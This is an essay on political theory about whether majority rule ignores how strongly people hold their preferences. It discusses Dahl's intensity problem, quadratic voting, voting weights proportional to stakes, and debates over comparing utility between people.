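# Strength of preference as a reason to prefer bargaining or quadratic voting to majority rule

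## Majority rule and Dahl's intensity problem

Majority rule settles a choice between two options by adopting the one with more supporters. It gives every voter the same weight and ignores intensity, which is how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. A majority that hardly cares can therefore defeat a minority that cares a great deal. Critics have long objected to this, and some want to replace majority rule, at least for some decisions, with a procedure that takes intensity into account. One such procedure is bargaining, in which the parties trade concessions until everyone accepts the deal. Another is quadratic voting, in which people may cast several votes on one question but pay a steeply rising price for them.

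The difficulty can arise in a group of three. Ann, Bob and Carol must choose between option 0 and option 1. Ann and Bob mildly prefer option 0, and getting it is worth 1 to each of them. Carol prefers option 1, and getting it is worth 3 to her. Under majority rule, option 0 wins by two votes to one, which produces a total gain of 2 instead of the 3 that option 1 would have produced. If the numbers mean the same thing for all three people, the group has chosen the option that does its members less good in total. Option 0 would still win if getting option 1 were worth 300 to Carol.

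Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, imagine the same problem in a town deciding whether to spend tax money on a park. The park is worth $100 each to 10,000 residents, many of them elderly people or parents of young children. It would leave each of the other 11,000 only $2 worse off, but they win the vote. The town forgoes a net benefit of $978,000, which is $1,000,000 in benefits minus $22,000 in costs. Dollars are a doubtful measure of how much people care, since the rich can offer more of them, but the example is plausible. The size of the majority makes no difference, since a majority of one would also have blocked the park.

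A ballot in such a vote carries only ordinal information, which is the order in which a person ranks the options. Cardinal information also includes the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the town could build a park, a library or a car park, and Carol ranks them in that order. If she adds that getting the park instead of the library matters ten times as much to her as getting the library instead of the car park, she has given cardinal information. This still describes only Carol's gaps relative to each other. Comparing her 3 with Ann's 1 requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more from a decision than another does. Whether anyone can make such judgements on good grounds is a hard question, and most of the case against majority rule depends on someone being able to.

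### What the theorems for majority rule assume

The best-known formal argument for majority rule works with ordinal information alone. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. In the notation of Hansen's *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (2009), a lecture on May's paper that borrows its title, each voter enters the calculation as a single number: 1 for someone who prefers x, −1 for someone who prefers y, and 0 for someone who is indifferent. A decision rule turns the list of these numbers into one number for the group, again 1, 0 or −1. May required the following of it:

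- Decisiveness: the rule yields exactly one answer for every possible list.
- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the answer stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the answer switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the group is tied or already favours x, and one voter moves towards x, then x wins outright.

In the proof, anonymity implies that only the number of voters on each side can matter. If the sides are equal and every voter switches, the totals don't change, so the outcome must stay the same. Neutrality also requires the outcome to reverse, and only a tie (0) is unchanged by reversal, so equal sides must tie. If one voter then moves towards x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner, and further moves towards x keep it the winner. By neutrality, the same holds for y, so the rule must be majority rule.

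May codes each voter as 1, 0 or −1. With option 1 in the place of x, Ann, Bob and Carol become the list (−1, −1, 1), whether option 1 is worth 3 to Carol or 300. The coding removes intensity before the four conditions are applied, and none of those conditions is itself a reason to ignore it.

The case for majority rule depends on how votes are coded. Suppose each voter can submit any number, positive for option 1 and negative for option 0, and the group adds the numbers up. This rule is decisive, anonymous and neutral. It is also positively responsive, because any voter's move towards an option breaks a tie in its favour. Majority rule now fails that last condition. If one voter submits 1 and another −1, there is a tie, and a count of heads still gives a tie when the first voter raises the 1 to 2. But the conditions don't single out a replacement, since adding up the square roots of the numbers,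 with their signs kept, also meets all four. The two rules disagree about Carol's case: −1 − 1 + 3 is positive, so option 1 wins, while −1 − 1 + 1.73 is negative, so option 0 wins. The conditions therefore don't settle how much weight Carol's intensity should get.

A defender of May can answer that the narrow coding is deliberate, because voters can exaggerate how strongly they feel more easily than they can misstate which option they prefer. This is a serious concern, but it is about honesty and measurement and needs a separate argument. The theorem is a reason for a group to use majority rule once it has decided to leave intensity out. It also covers only two options. With three or more, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

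A different defence of majority rule starts from the interests of a person who has to live under it. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a community should have to agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. The person choosing the rule does not know which proposals will come up or who will side with her, and she wants the policies she supports to pass and the ones she opposes to fail as often as possible. Rae's answer was simple majority, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that no other rule serves this aim as well.

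Three voters are again enough to show why. Suppose each supports a proposal with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Under unanimity, a voter loses when she supports a proposal and at least one of the others does not, which happens with probability 1/2 × 3/4, or 3/8. If one supporter is enough to pass a proposal, she loses when she opposes it and at least one of the others supports it, also with probability 3/8. Under majority rule, she loses only when both of the others disagree with her, which has probability 1/4. Majority rule still does best if every voter's probability of support is some other p between 0 and 1. The probability of losing is then p(1 − p) under majority rule, p(1 − p)(1 + p) under unanimity, and p(1 − p)(2 − p) when one supporter is enough.

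The weak point is the phrase "as seldom as possible", because counting defeats treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that on every issue, as in the case of Ann, Bob and Carol, one member has an intensity of 3 and the other two have an intensity of 1. Chance picks the intense member afresh each time, and all three still toss a coin for which side they take. Over twelve issues under majority rule, each member can expect three defeats at an average intensity of 5/3, for a total of 5. If the group instead follows the side with the larger sum of intensities, the member at 3 always wins, since 3 is more than 1 + 1. Each member can then expect to be a mild voter on eight of the twelve issues and to lose half of those, which makes four defeats at an intensity of 1 each. She is defeated more often than under majority rule, but the total intensity of her defeats falls from 5 to 4.

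In this example, majority rule is the best of the rules that only count heads, though a rule that uses more information beats it. Unanimity, which also only counts heads, can do better for people who fear having a policy forced on them much more than they regret seeing a good one blocked, a case that matters for the history of constitutions. With three voters, majority rule gives each member a 1/8 chance of having a policy she opposes imposed and a 1/8 chance of having one she favors blocked. Unanimity removes the risk of imposition but raises the chance of blockage to 3/8, so she should prefer it if an imposition is more than twice as bad for her as a blockage. Posner and Weyl list the results of May, Rae and Taylor among the theorems according to which majority rule does well only under narrow conditions, and that seems right on the question of intensity.

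### Dahl's version of the problem

The political theorist Willmoore Kendall traced his interest in the intensity problem to a conversation in 1937 or 1938, before there was a literature on it. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, gave the problem its standard form in lectures on democratic theory that were published as a book in 1956. The book, reissued as *A Preface to Democratic Theory, Expanded Edition* (2013), begins with James Madison, the member of the American constitutional convention who argued most carefully for restraints on majorities. Dahl reconstructs Madison's reasoning as a chain of hypotheses: any group without an external check will tyrannise over others, this is true of majorities as well as minorities, and a republic therefore needs checks on both. Tyranny, in this reconstruction, means any severe deprivation of a natural right. This definition is a problem for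 the argument because Madison and his contemporaries never agreed on what the natural rights were, or on how much a government could limit them before it became tyrannical.

Intensity seems to offer a way around that. In his fourth chapter, "Equality, Diversity, and Intensity", Dahl treats it as something like a modern, psychological replacement for natural rights. Instead of listing the things that majorities may not touch, one asks how much the people on each side care. A modern Madison would want a government that stops a fairly apathetic majority from forcing its policy on a minority that cares intensely. Intensity can justify protecting more than natural rights do, which is partly a drawback, because a right protects only certain interests, while people can feel intensely about anything, including keeping other people down.

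Dahl sorts disagreements by how many people are on each side and how strongly they feel. When most people hold moderate and similar views, opinion has a single peak, and a policy near it is acceptable to most of them. When two camps of about equal size strongly hold opposite views, opinion has two peaks, and no way of counting votes will reconcile the losers. The American Civil War is the usual example. When the majority feels strongly and the minority does not, counting votes equally gives the same result as weighting them by strength of feeling. The difficult case is a large camp with mild preferences facing a smaller camp that cares very much, as in Carol's situation. Dahl considers this case the nearest modern equivalent of what Madison feared.

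Dahl's reasons for concern are partly moral. Someone may find majority rule reasonable when both sides care about equally, but intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers x and a minority almost as large very strongly prefers y. He wrote that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation." Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, object that he gives no ethical ground for treating the two cases differently. They have a point, because Dahl reports that people would find the result intolerable but does not say why they would be right. Utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's gains and losses on a common scale, could provide a reason, but Dahl does not commit himself to it.

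His other reason, stability, is stronger. A minority that keeps losing on what it cares about most has less and less reason to go on obeying. Posner and Weyl likewise say that people with intense preferences have strong incentives to rebel or secede when the political process repeatedly victimises them. But the argument from stability gives a government no reason to listen to a minority that cares intensely but is too weak, scattered or frightened to make trouble.

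Dahl also doubted that anyone could tell how intense a preference is. Other people cannot observe what a person feels and have to go by what she says and does. Opinion polls that offer "strongly agree" and "mildly agree" record what she says, but two people may use "strongly" differently, and anyone who knows that a stronger answer will bring her more influence has a motive to give one. Morgan, a philosopher, calls this perplexity "peculiar" in an early reply, *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's “Preface”* (1957). He points out that when his head aches, no evidence will convince him that it does not. But a voting rule deals with other people's feelings, and each person's certainty about her own does not help an official who must rank them. Morgan's stronger complaint is that the ethical questions are the central ones and that Dahl, like most empirically minded political scientists, declines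 to wrestle with them.

Dahl found that neither the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws nor the equal representation of the states in the Senate solves the intensity problem. These are the two institutions usually credited with letting an intense minority hold off a majority that cares less, which Americans often say the framers designed the constitution to do. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on Dahl's book, quotes his conclusion: "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules."

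The Senate does a poor job of protecting minorities with strong preferences. Each state elects two senators whatever its population, so a voter in a small state has more weight than a voter in a large one on every question, including those she doesn't care about. Meanwhile, a minority that makes up a tenth of the people in every state controls no seats, even if it cares about one law above everything else. Protection therefore depends on where a minority's members live. A minority with weak preferences can also obstruct a majority with strong ones if its members live in the right states.

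Courts fail for a different reason. Presidents choose the judges and senators confirm them, so a coalition that keeps winning elections will eventually have sympathetic judges. Posner and Weyl observe that a minority may gain influence over the judiciary when a long-dominant party that appointed many judges loses power. The minority that a court protects in those circumstances is a former majority, which may or may not care strongly about the law in question.

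Two American examples are not enough to establish that there is "no solution." They show that these devices assign extra power by place or by date of appointment, and that neither tracks intensity. Some other procedure might track it, and advocates of quadratic voting later claimed that theirs does.

### Supermajorities, vetoes and extra votes

Posner, a law professor, and Weyl, an economist, cover far more constitutions than Dahl did. Their article proposes quadratic voting as the solution, and at the time they were the founders of a start-up that meant to commercialise it, so one should expect them to be hard on the alternatives. Their criticisms mostly hold up anyway, because they depend on how the devices work and hardly at all on one's opinion of quadratic voting.

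The oldest device that Posner and Weyl discuss, the Spartan assembly's vote by shouting, is also the only one that measures intensity directly. Judges shut in a nearby house, where they could hear the crowd but not see it, decided which side was louder. The volume reflected both how many people were shouting and how much they cared, so a passionate minority, if not too small, could drown out a half-hearted majority. But a Spartan who barely cared could easily shout as loudly as one who cared a great deal. Posner and Weyl think that fear of seeming insincere in front of one's neighbours may have kept this in check. That restraint seems unlikely to survive in a large electorate with a secret ballot.

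Most later devices make it harder for a majority to act. The Athenians had let a single assembly decide almost everything by majority, but after losing the Peloponnesian War they required measures to win the agreement of additional bodies. The Roman Republic gave its social orders ways to block each other. Medieval Italian communes elected leaders by two-thirds, or sometimes unanimously. The United States Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty and two-thirds of both houses to override a president's veto. Having two houses has a similar effect because different groups of people elect them, so a bill that satisfies the middle voter in one group will usually need the support of more than half of the other group as well.

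All these rules let a large enough minority block a change, which often helps a minority with a great deal to lose, but they don't distinguish that minority from any other. If Ann, Bob and Carol use a two-thirds rule, option 0 still wins because Ann and Bob are two-thirds of the group. Under unanimity, the outcome depends on which option is already in place. Carol can block a move away from option 1, but Ann or Bob can just as easily block a move away from option 0. A veto has the same effect whether the person using it values it at 1 or at 3.

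Such rules therefore protect minorities who want to be left alone but do little for those who want the law changed. Posner and Weyl describe a "conservative" tyranny of the majority, in which a majority with weak preferences blocks a law that would greatly benefit a few people. Their examples are civil rights laws and same-sex marriage. A higher threshold hurts such a minority because it must find more allies. Anthony McGann, a political scientist they cite, concludes from this that minorities are safer under simple majority rule, where they need fewer partners to change the law.

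The other problem is paralysis. If everyone must consent, anyone can hold out for a payment, and a project that would benefit them all may fail while they haggle. This is the usual explanation for why the permanent members of the UN Security Council agree on so little. Thresholds short of unanimity cause milder forms of the same problem. Posner and Weyl point to the American debt ceiling crises, in which a determined minority held up measures that were clearly in the public interest. They present Rome as the worst case, where powerful men broke the deadlocks by unconstitutional means, and civil war and dictatorship followed.

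A constitution can also give some people more votes than others. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and the International Monetary Fund gives more votes to countries that contribute more money. John Stuart Mill wanted extra votes for the educated. Unequal voting makes some sense in companies, because a person with more shares usually has more at stake. As a general answer to the intensity problem, it fails for the same reason as the Senate. People keep their extra votes on questions they barely care about, and can use them to override others who care more.

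The ugliest case in the survey is the Three-Fifths Compromise, which gave slaveholding states additional House seats for the people they held as slaves. Posner and Weyl class it with the devices that protect an intense minority, here the states that wanted to preserve slavery, against a majority of states with a weaker interest in abolishing it. That description is accurate on its own terms, but it leaves out the preferences of enslaved people, who felt more strongly about slavery than anyone. The compromise used their numbers to give more power to the men who owned them. Any argument from intensity presupposes an answer to who belongs to the group, and a method that perfectly weighs the preferences of those allowed to vote can still produce a monstrous result.

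The survey shows that these devices give a minority a fixed amount of power, even though the intensity of its preferences changes from one question to the next. The minority will therefore sometimes have too little power and sometimes too much. Posner and Weyl conclude that no existing system matches a minority's power to the strength of its interest in a particular decision.

### Replies on behalf of the majority

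Some theorists think the problem is less serious than it appears. Henry Mayo, in a 1960 textbook that Kendall and Carey quote, asks whether it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm 50 per cent plus one to overrule the passionate remainder. He replies, "In such artificial terms the answer is yes." He still favors counting votes equally, and the only justification Kendall and Carey find in his book is that the situation would not arise, except possibly with "alienated or permanent" minorities.

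The exception is large, since writers on majority tyranny have mostly had permanent minorities in mind. The problem also remains when the losers change from one vote to the next. In an example from Posner and Weyl, a government project brings 100 to each of two groups and costs a third group 300. Two of the three groups vote for it. If the groups take turns being the third, then after three such projects each has gained 200 and lost 300. Every group is 100 worse off, though none is a permanent minority. Mayo could say that a sensible electorate would notice and stop. Perhaps it would, but then something other than majority rule would be protecting the groups.

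Dahl thought that American democracy had lasted because most citizens agreed on basic values, which eliminated the alternatives likely to provoke deep conflict before a question came to a vote. Within that agreement, organised groups continually bargained over policy while most people paid little attention. Krouse's *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982), a study of how Dahl's theory changed over time, quotes his phrase for this, government by "minorities". On this view, intensity already counts for a good deal in ordinary politics, because people who care about a question turn up, organise and lobby, while those who do not care stay at home.

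How far that helps an intense minority depends on its ability to organise. Dahl thought a legitimate, active group would very likely get a real hearing at some point before a decision. But Krouse reports that Dahl's own evidence showed Americans of lower social class were less active in politics. Critics accused Dahl of presenting rule by elites as democracy. Lobbying takes money, time and connections as well as strong feelings, so the pressure on a legislature reflects all of these. A consensus on basic values will also protect a minority only if the minority's claims fall within it, and in 1956, the year of Dahl's book, those of black southerners did not.

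Kendall and Carey take a different approach, starting with an example. Mr and Mrs Jones and Mr and Mrs Smith are having coffee at the dinner table and deciding whether to play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music on the radio, or sit and talk. Three of them have mild preferences. Mr Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon while working, and cannot face anything except sitting and talking, though he will grudgingly go along if the others choose something else. Kendall and Carey note that some theorists think Mr Smith should obviously have his way, because this is fairer and less likely to start a quarrel.

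Kendall and Carey reject the general principle that intense preferences should prevail "just because they are intense". They argue instead that a government that overrides strong feelings defeats itself, because it loses cooperation that would have helped it carry out its own aims. They recommend a system in which participants can correctly anticipate each other's reactions before they act. A majority that can foresee how bitterly a measure will be resented may moderate or drop it, and a minority that can foresee the majority's impatience may ask for less. They do not think elections can achieve this because, on their reading of the opinion research, voters cannot express even their own real preferences through an election, let alone predict how their decisions will affect other people's willingness to cooperate. Representatives who deal with one another for years have a better chance of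 anticipating each other's reactions.

Most citizens neither know nor care much about most issues, and Kendall and Carey also compare them to a jury before which the advocates and opponents of a change must plead. The comparison is appealing because it treats the majority's indifference as something like impartiality. But Ann and Bob are not impartial. Each gains 1 if option 0 wins, which is too little to make them pay attention but enough to give them a reason to vote for it.

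Kendall and Carey also distinguish preferring to do something from doing it out of duty, which should trouble anyone who hopes to add up intensities. A man with his month's pay in his pocket may want above all to disappear and start again, but still go home to a family that drives him to despair, because he thinks it his duty. Kendall and Carey refuse to say that he "prefers" to go home. If they are right, a procedure that recorded only the strength of his desires would count him in favour of leaving.

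Anticipation has the same limitation as Dahl's argument from stability. A majority has reason to anticipate the reactions only of people whose reactions can hurt it. Mr Smith can spoil the evening, but a guest who was just as miserable and too polite to show it would sit through the chamber music. Kendall and Carey's own treatment of the Civil War shows this limitation. They deny that the war was the great failure of the American system. They argue that a well-made system can only let each side foresee how the other will react, and they give the American system an A+ because John C. Calhoun, the leading defender of the slaveholding South, had warned the Senate in 1850 that agitation over slavery would end in disunion. North and South may well have understood each other, but about four million enslaved people had no part in the exchange. They had no senator to issue warnings on their behalf,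 and they were not free to withhold their cooperation.

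## What intensity is and whether it can be compared between people

Carol's 3 could stand for how strongly she prefers option 1, how much the decision will change her life, how much she would pay to get her way, how sure she is that option 1 is right, or how much trouble she would go to for it. These tend to rise and fall together, so people often talk as if they were one thing. When one is high and another is low, an argument for giving weight to the first may not support giving weight to the second.

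### Feelings, interests, money and effort

Stakes are how much a decision affects a person's interests, regardless of how she feels about it. Suppose a quarry worker has breathed dust for twenty years, is used to his cough, and hardly cares whether the council limits dust. The limit might add years to his life, so his stakes are high, but his intensity is close to zero. A procedure that counts intensity would give him almost no influence, while one that counts stakes would give him a good deal, though he may not use it, or may use it to oppose the limit. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, mention a more serious case, in which women expressly support decisions that keep them subordinate. They call such cases particularly difficult and do not resolve them.

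Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get the outcome she prefers. It depends on how much she has, so a landlord's $1,000 and a cleaner's $50 may reflect equally strong preferences. Money can also be a misleading measure of a single person's preference. Suppose the council plans to run a road through a graveyard. A widow with small savings can offer only $200 to save her husband's grave, but would refuse any sum to let the road through. Neither answer is obviously the right measure of how much she cares.

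A strong preference may also come from moral conviction rather than self-interest. An egg farmer may vote to ban cages because he has come to think them cruel, though the ban will cost him his living. He counts among the ban's strongest supporters if the group adds up what its members want, but among the losers if it adds up what they stand to gain. It is hard to say which method is right. Being twice as sure that cages are cruel does not make them twice as cruel, but a procedure that ignored convictions would leave out much of politics. Adding up intensities may also count the same interest twice. If Ann supports option 1 out of concern for Carol, the sum includes Carol's interest once through Ann's preference and again through Carol's own. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't worry much about voters who look beyond their own interests, since they expect such voters to strengthen the majority for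 good options, which will be true if the voters' convictions are sound.

Effort is the evidence of intensity that politicians see most often. But a retired man with free evenings may come to every planning meeting, while a nurse who works nights and cares more about the plan comes to none. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that abstention can sometimes correct for the way equal votes ignore differences in what people have at stake. If 40 per cent of the electorate has a lot at stake and all of them vote, they will beat the other 60 per cent if less than two-thirds of that group votes. But turnout has the same weakness as other kinds of effort, because some people stay at home when voting is hard for them, and they may have the most to lose.

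### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse, a philosopher, and Fleurbaey, an economist, want to replace equality of power with the principle that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They measure stakes by human flourishing instead of money, and say that feeling strongly about a question does not by itself entitle anyone to extra power. The principle therefore supports bargaining or quadratic voting only where intensity is a good guide to stakes, which it is not in the quarry worker's case.

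One argument for the principle is that it fits much of what democracies already do. Citizens have equal votes in national elections, where their stakes are roughly equal. Towns decide local matters themselves because outsiders have little or no stake in them. Each person decides alone what to believe or where to live because only she has a stake in the matter. Anyone who thinks that democracy simply means equal power has to explain why the whole world does not vote on every decision.

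Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend the principle on grounds of respect, autonomy and results. Equal votes may express equal respect when everyone has about the same to lose, but people about to lose their homes will see little respect in being outvoted by neighbours who lose nothing. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) illustrates the point about autonomy with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters greatly to a different person, who supports it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are proportional to stakes, and each supporter's stake exceeds the two opponents' stakes combined, all three pass, and each person gets her way on the proposal that matters most to her.

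The argument from results is a small theorem. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that turns this into a social value. In a vote between x and y, each person's weight is the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)), and people are assumed to vote for their own interests. The side with more total weight then stands to gain more, measured by f, than the other side stands to lose, so the winner is always the option with the larger sum of f(I). Because these sums rank all the options, majority cycles disappear. If f leaves I(x) unchanged, Ann, Bob and Carol have weights of 1, 1 and 3, and option 1 wins. If f is the square root, a person who rises from 1 to 4 has a weight of 1, and so does a person who rises from 100 to 121, so a gain of 3 for the first counts as much as a gain of 21 for the second. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use this kind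 of function to give priority to people who are badly off.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who knew the stakes this precisely would still need a vote to pick the winner, because stakes give the size of a person's interest but not its direction. A city may know that a rent law matters more to tenants than to landlords without knowing whether the tenants want it.

A voting rule may not need very precise estimates of voters' stakes. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, give the example of a proposal to allow taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Suppose that 10 per cent of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, who would each gain 100 if it passed, and 90 per cent are homeowners, who would each gain 1 if it failed. For every hundred residents, accepting the proposal is worth 1,000 and rejecting it is worth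 90, but it loses by nine to one. Without information about stakes, any voting rule that doesn't use chance can pick an option that is worse than the best one by an unlimited factor. Flanigan and colleagues prove that this factor is at most the number of options if each person's vote for her first choice is weighted by the gap between her best and worst outcomes. This limit is weak but much better than none, and if the estimates of stakes are off by some factor, it rises by the same factor.

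With more than two options, it is unclear what counts as a voter's stakes. Flanigan and colleagues ask whether a voter who values three options at 1, 1 and 0 has more at stake than one who values them at 1, 0 and 0. The gap between best and worst is the same for both, but the first voter's total is twice as large. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes separately for each pair of options. Then the first voter has nothing at stake between the first two options and the second has nothing at stake between the last two, so neither has higher stakes in general. This seems right, though a town with ten options would need 45 sets of weights, one for each pair.

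Angell and Huseby accept proportionality but object to priority for the badly off. In their example, A's life plans depend on a decision, but she already has what justice entitles her to. The decision barely affects B, who has slightly less than his due. They say that B would have the larger stake on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view. That looks like a misreading, because the weights in the theorem depend on what the decision changes. Using the square root again, if A would fall from 100 to 64 and B from 81 to 80, A's weight is 2 and B's is about 0.06. Their other objections are better. People disagree about what justice requires, and whoever chose f and the measure of interests would settle much of that disagreement before anyone voted. Extra weight may also harm the people it is meant to help. If a poor man votes for a politician whose policies make him poorer, he will have even more weight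 at the next election and may use it to re-elect her.

A different worry comes from expensive tastes, the philosophers' term for tastes that make a person costly to satisfy, such as a cultivated need for fine wine. The political equivalent might be a man who has taught himself to find any building above two storeys unbearable, living among neighbours who have learned to put up with towers. If intensity earns influence, he has more than they do because he became more sensitive and they became more tolerant. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggested that having many interests resembles having expensive tastes for voting power, and proposed giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reply that another person's say in one more decision takes nothing from me if that decision does not affect me. This is true, but the tower does affect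 the neighbours, and every extra vote he gets for his distress makes theirs count for less.

Preferences about how other people live are a more serious problem. Suppose Carol's desire to practise her religion has an intensity of 8, and Ann and Bob, who find it repellent, each want her to stop with an intensity of 5. She loses by 10 to 8. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can protect Carol because they count interests, and on their view Ann and Bob have no stake in her beliefs, however strongly they feel. A rule that counts intensity cannot protect her this way, so it needs rights or a limit on what people may vote about. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of their view will filter out interests in harming others, but they do not argue for the filter or say who should operate it. Filtering is difficult because the egg farmer's vote is also about how other people run their farms, and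 many people would want to count it.

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny object to unequal votes of any kind because they hold that people with unequal votes cannot relate to each other as equals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that they can, and suggests that unequal votes are sometimes more just even by the standard of equal relations. In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca considers avoiding the dispute by keeping votes equal and asking citizens to weigh everyone's stakes when they make up their minds. That would have saved the renters in Cambridge if enough homeowners had been willing to do it. Ordinary people seem less attached to equal votes than Anderson and Kolodny. In Dimdins's study of imaginary municipal construction decisions, participants were equally satisfied with proportional and equal voting, and rated proportional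 voting more favourably when they had more information about the stakes.

### Cardinal utility from lotteries

Most economists prefer to start from what people choose rather than decide what is good for them. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get cardinal information from choices between lotteries.

In Carol's ranking of the park, the library and the car park, the first gap was ten times as large as the second. An observer can discover this from her choices by giving the park the number 1 and the car park the number 0, and then offering her either the library for certain or a ticket that yields the park with probability p and the car park otherwise. She takes the ticket when p is close to 1 and the library when p is close to 0. The library's number is the value of p at which she is indifferent. For Carol it is 1/11, so the gap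 between park and library is 10/11 and the gap between library and car park is 1/11.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for any number of outcomes if a person's choices meet three conditions. She must be able to rank all lotteries in a single order of preference. No outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, decides her choice. And if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same third lottery into both in the same proportion must not change that preference. Each outcome can then be given a number, its utility to her, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

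Other numbers would fit equally well. If we multiply all of Carol's numbers by ten, the park is 10, the library 10/11 and the car park 0. A ticket with a 1/11 chance of the park now has an expected utility of 10/11, the same as the library, so she is indifferent at the same point as before. We could multiply her numbers by any positive number, or add any constant to all of them, and they would still describe her choices. The ratio between the gaps in her utilities stays the same, but the absolute size of the gaps has no meaning.

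For one person this is harmless. For three it decides who wins:

| Scale | Sum for option 0 | Sum for option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Ann's numbers multiplied by ten | 10 + 1 = 11 | 3 |
| Everyone's numbers multiplied by ten | 10 + 10 = 20 | 30 |

Nothing that Ann, Bob or Carol would ever choose differs between the first row and the second, but option 1 has the larger sum in one and option 0 in the other. The third row is harmless because everyone has the same multiplier. Adding utilities therefore makes sense only if something fixes one person's unit relative to another's. (The Nash bargaining solution multiplies gains instead of adding them, and so does not depend on the units.)

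Lotteries have two further limitations. First, the numbers mix strength of preference with attitude to risk. Suppose a man feels that the library lies halfway between the car park and the park, but hates gambling and refuses any ticket that offers less than a 4/5 chance of the park. The method puts his library at 4/5, and anyone who reads this as intensity will conclude that he hardly minds losing the park. Second, when there are only two options, as in a majority vote, lotteries can't measure how much someone cares unless a third outcome is added for comparison. If Ann prefers option 0, she will choose whichever ticket gives it the higher probability, whether it is worth 1 to her or 300.

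### Robbins, Arrow and the missing unit

The British economist Lionel Robbins did most to persuade economists that observation could not supply a unit for comparing intensity between people. In 1938 he retold a story in which an official in India told a high-caste Brahmin that the law should count everyone's happiness equally. The Brahmin replied that this could not be right, since he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but he could think of no experiment that would prove him wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was a moral assumption, which he was happy to make but which economists should not present as a finding.

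Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote a more technical statement of the same doubt by Luce and Raiffa, who wrote a well-known 1957 textbook on game theory. People can compare two thermometers by dipping both in boiling water, but Luce and Raiffa could see no similar "outside thing" that two people could both measure to find how their units of utility were related.

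Arrow built this scepticism into the conditions of his impossibility theorem by allowing a voting rule to use only people's rankings. He also required that the group's choice between two options depend only on how its members rank those two, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet this condition, respect unanimous preferences, produce a consistent ranking in every case and avoid making one person a dictator. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if people submit cardinal utilities that cannot be compared between people. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on control engineering that borrows from this literature, points out that the limit changes once some comparisons are allowed. Arrow was less hostile to adding up utilities than his theorem might suggest. Caradonna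 and Raines quote him as saying in a 1987 interview, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

The complaint against majority rule depends on comparing the strength of different people's preferences, so if scepticism this thorough were right, Dahl's intensity problem would rest on a confusion. Few people can really accept such scepticism about the renters in Cambridge, and much work since the 1950s has tried to explain what justifies them in rejecting it.

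### Harsanyi, Sen and relative utilitarianism

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proposed that a moral judgement is the preference of an impartial observer who does not know which member of the group she will be. If she has an equal chance of being Ann, Bob or Carol, her expected utility is 2/3 under option 0 and 1 under option 1, so she chooses option 1. In general, she chooses the option with the highest average utility.

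The observer must imagine having each person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. To reach 2/3 and 1, she has to know whether she would rather be Ann with option 0 or Carol with option 1, which is the comparison the sceptics say nobody can make. Harsanyi thought people make it all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's place. He also thought that differences in taste are caused by upbringing and constitution, so observers who fully understood the causes would agree. They might, but the Brahmin could go through the same exercise and report that being a Brahmin is ten times as intense, and Harsanyi could only answer that the Brahmin had done it badly.

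Harsanyi's other argument, in the same article, does not use the observer. It assumes that every member's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group's preferences satisfy them too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights. Giving Ann a weight of 10 has the same effect as multiplying her utilities by 10, so the theorem is compatible with every row of the table above.

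Someone who had found the right weights might still object to the result of the sum. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. If Carol were one, a utilitarian group would have to let her win every vote. Harsanyi's impartial observer would agree, since even a one-in-three chance of being Carol would be worth the risk of being one of the others. Real people are presumably not utility monsters, but a procedure that relies on their own reports of how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate.

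Sen argued that we can sometimes compare gains and losses between people without matching their units exactly. His example was the claim that Nero's delight at the burning of Rome did not make up for the suffering of the other Romans. People who say this must assume some limit on the weight given to Nero's gain, because with a large enough weight it would exceed everyone else's loss. But they don't need to know the exact weight for each Roman. They only need to rule out the absurd weights and check that all the others give the same answer.

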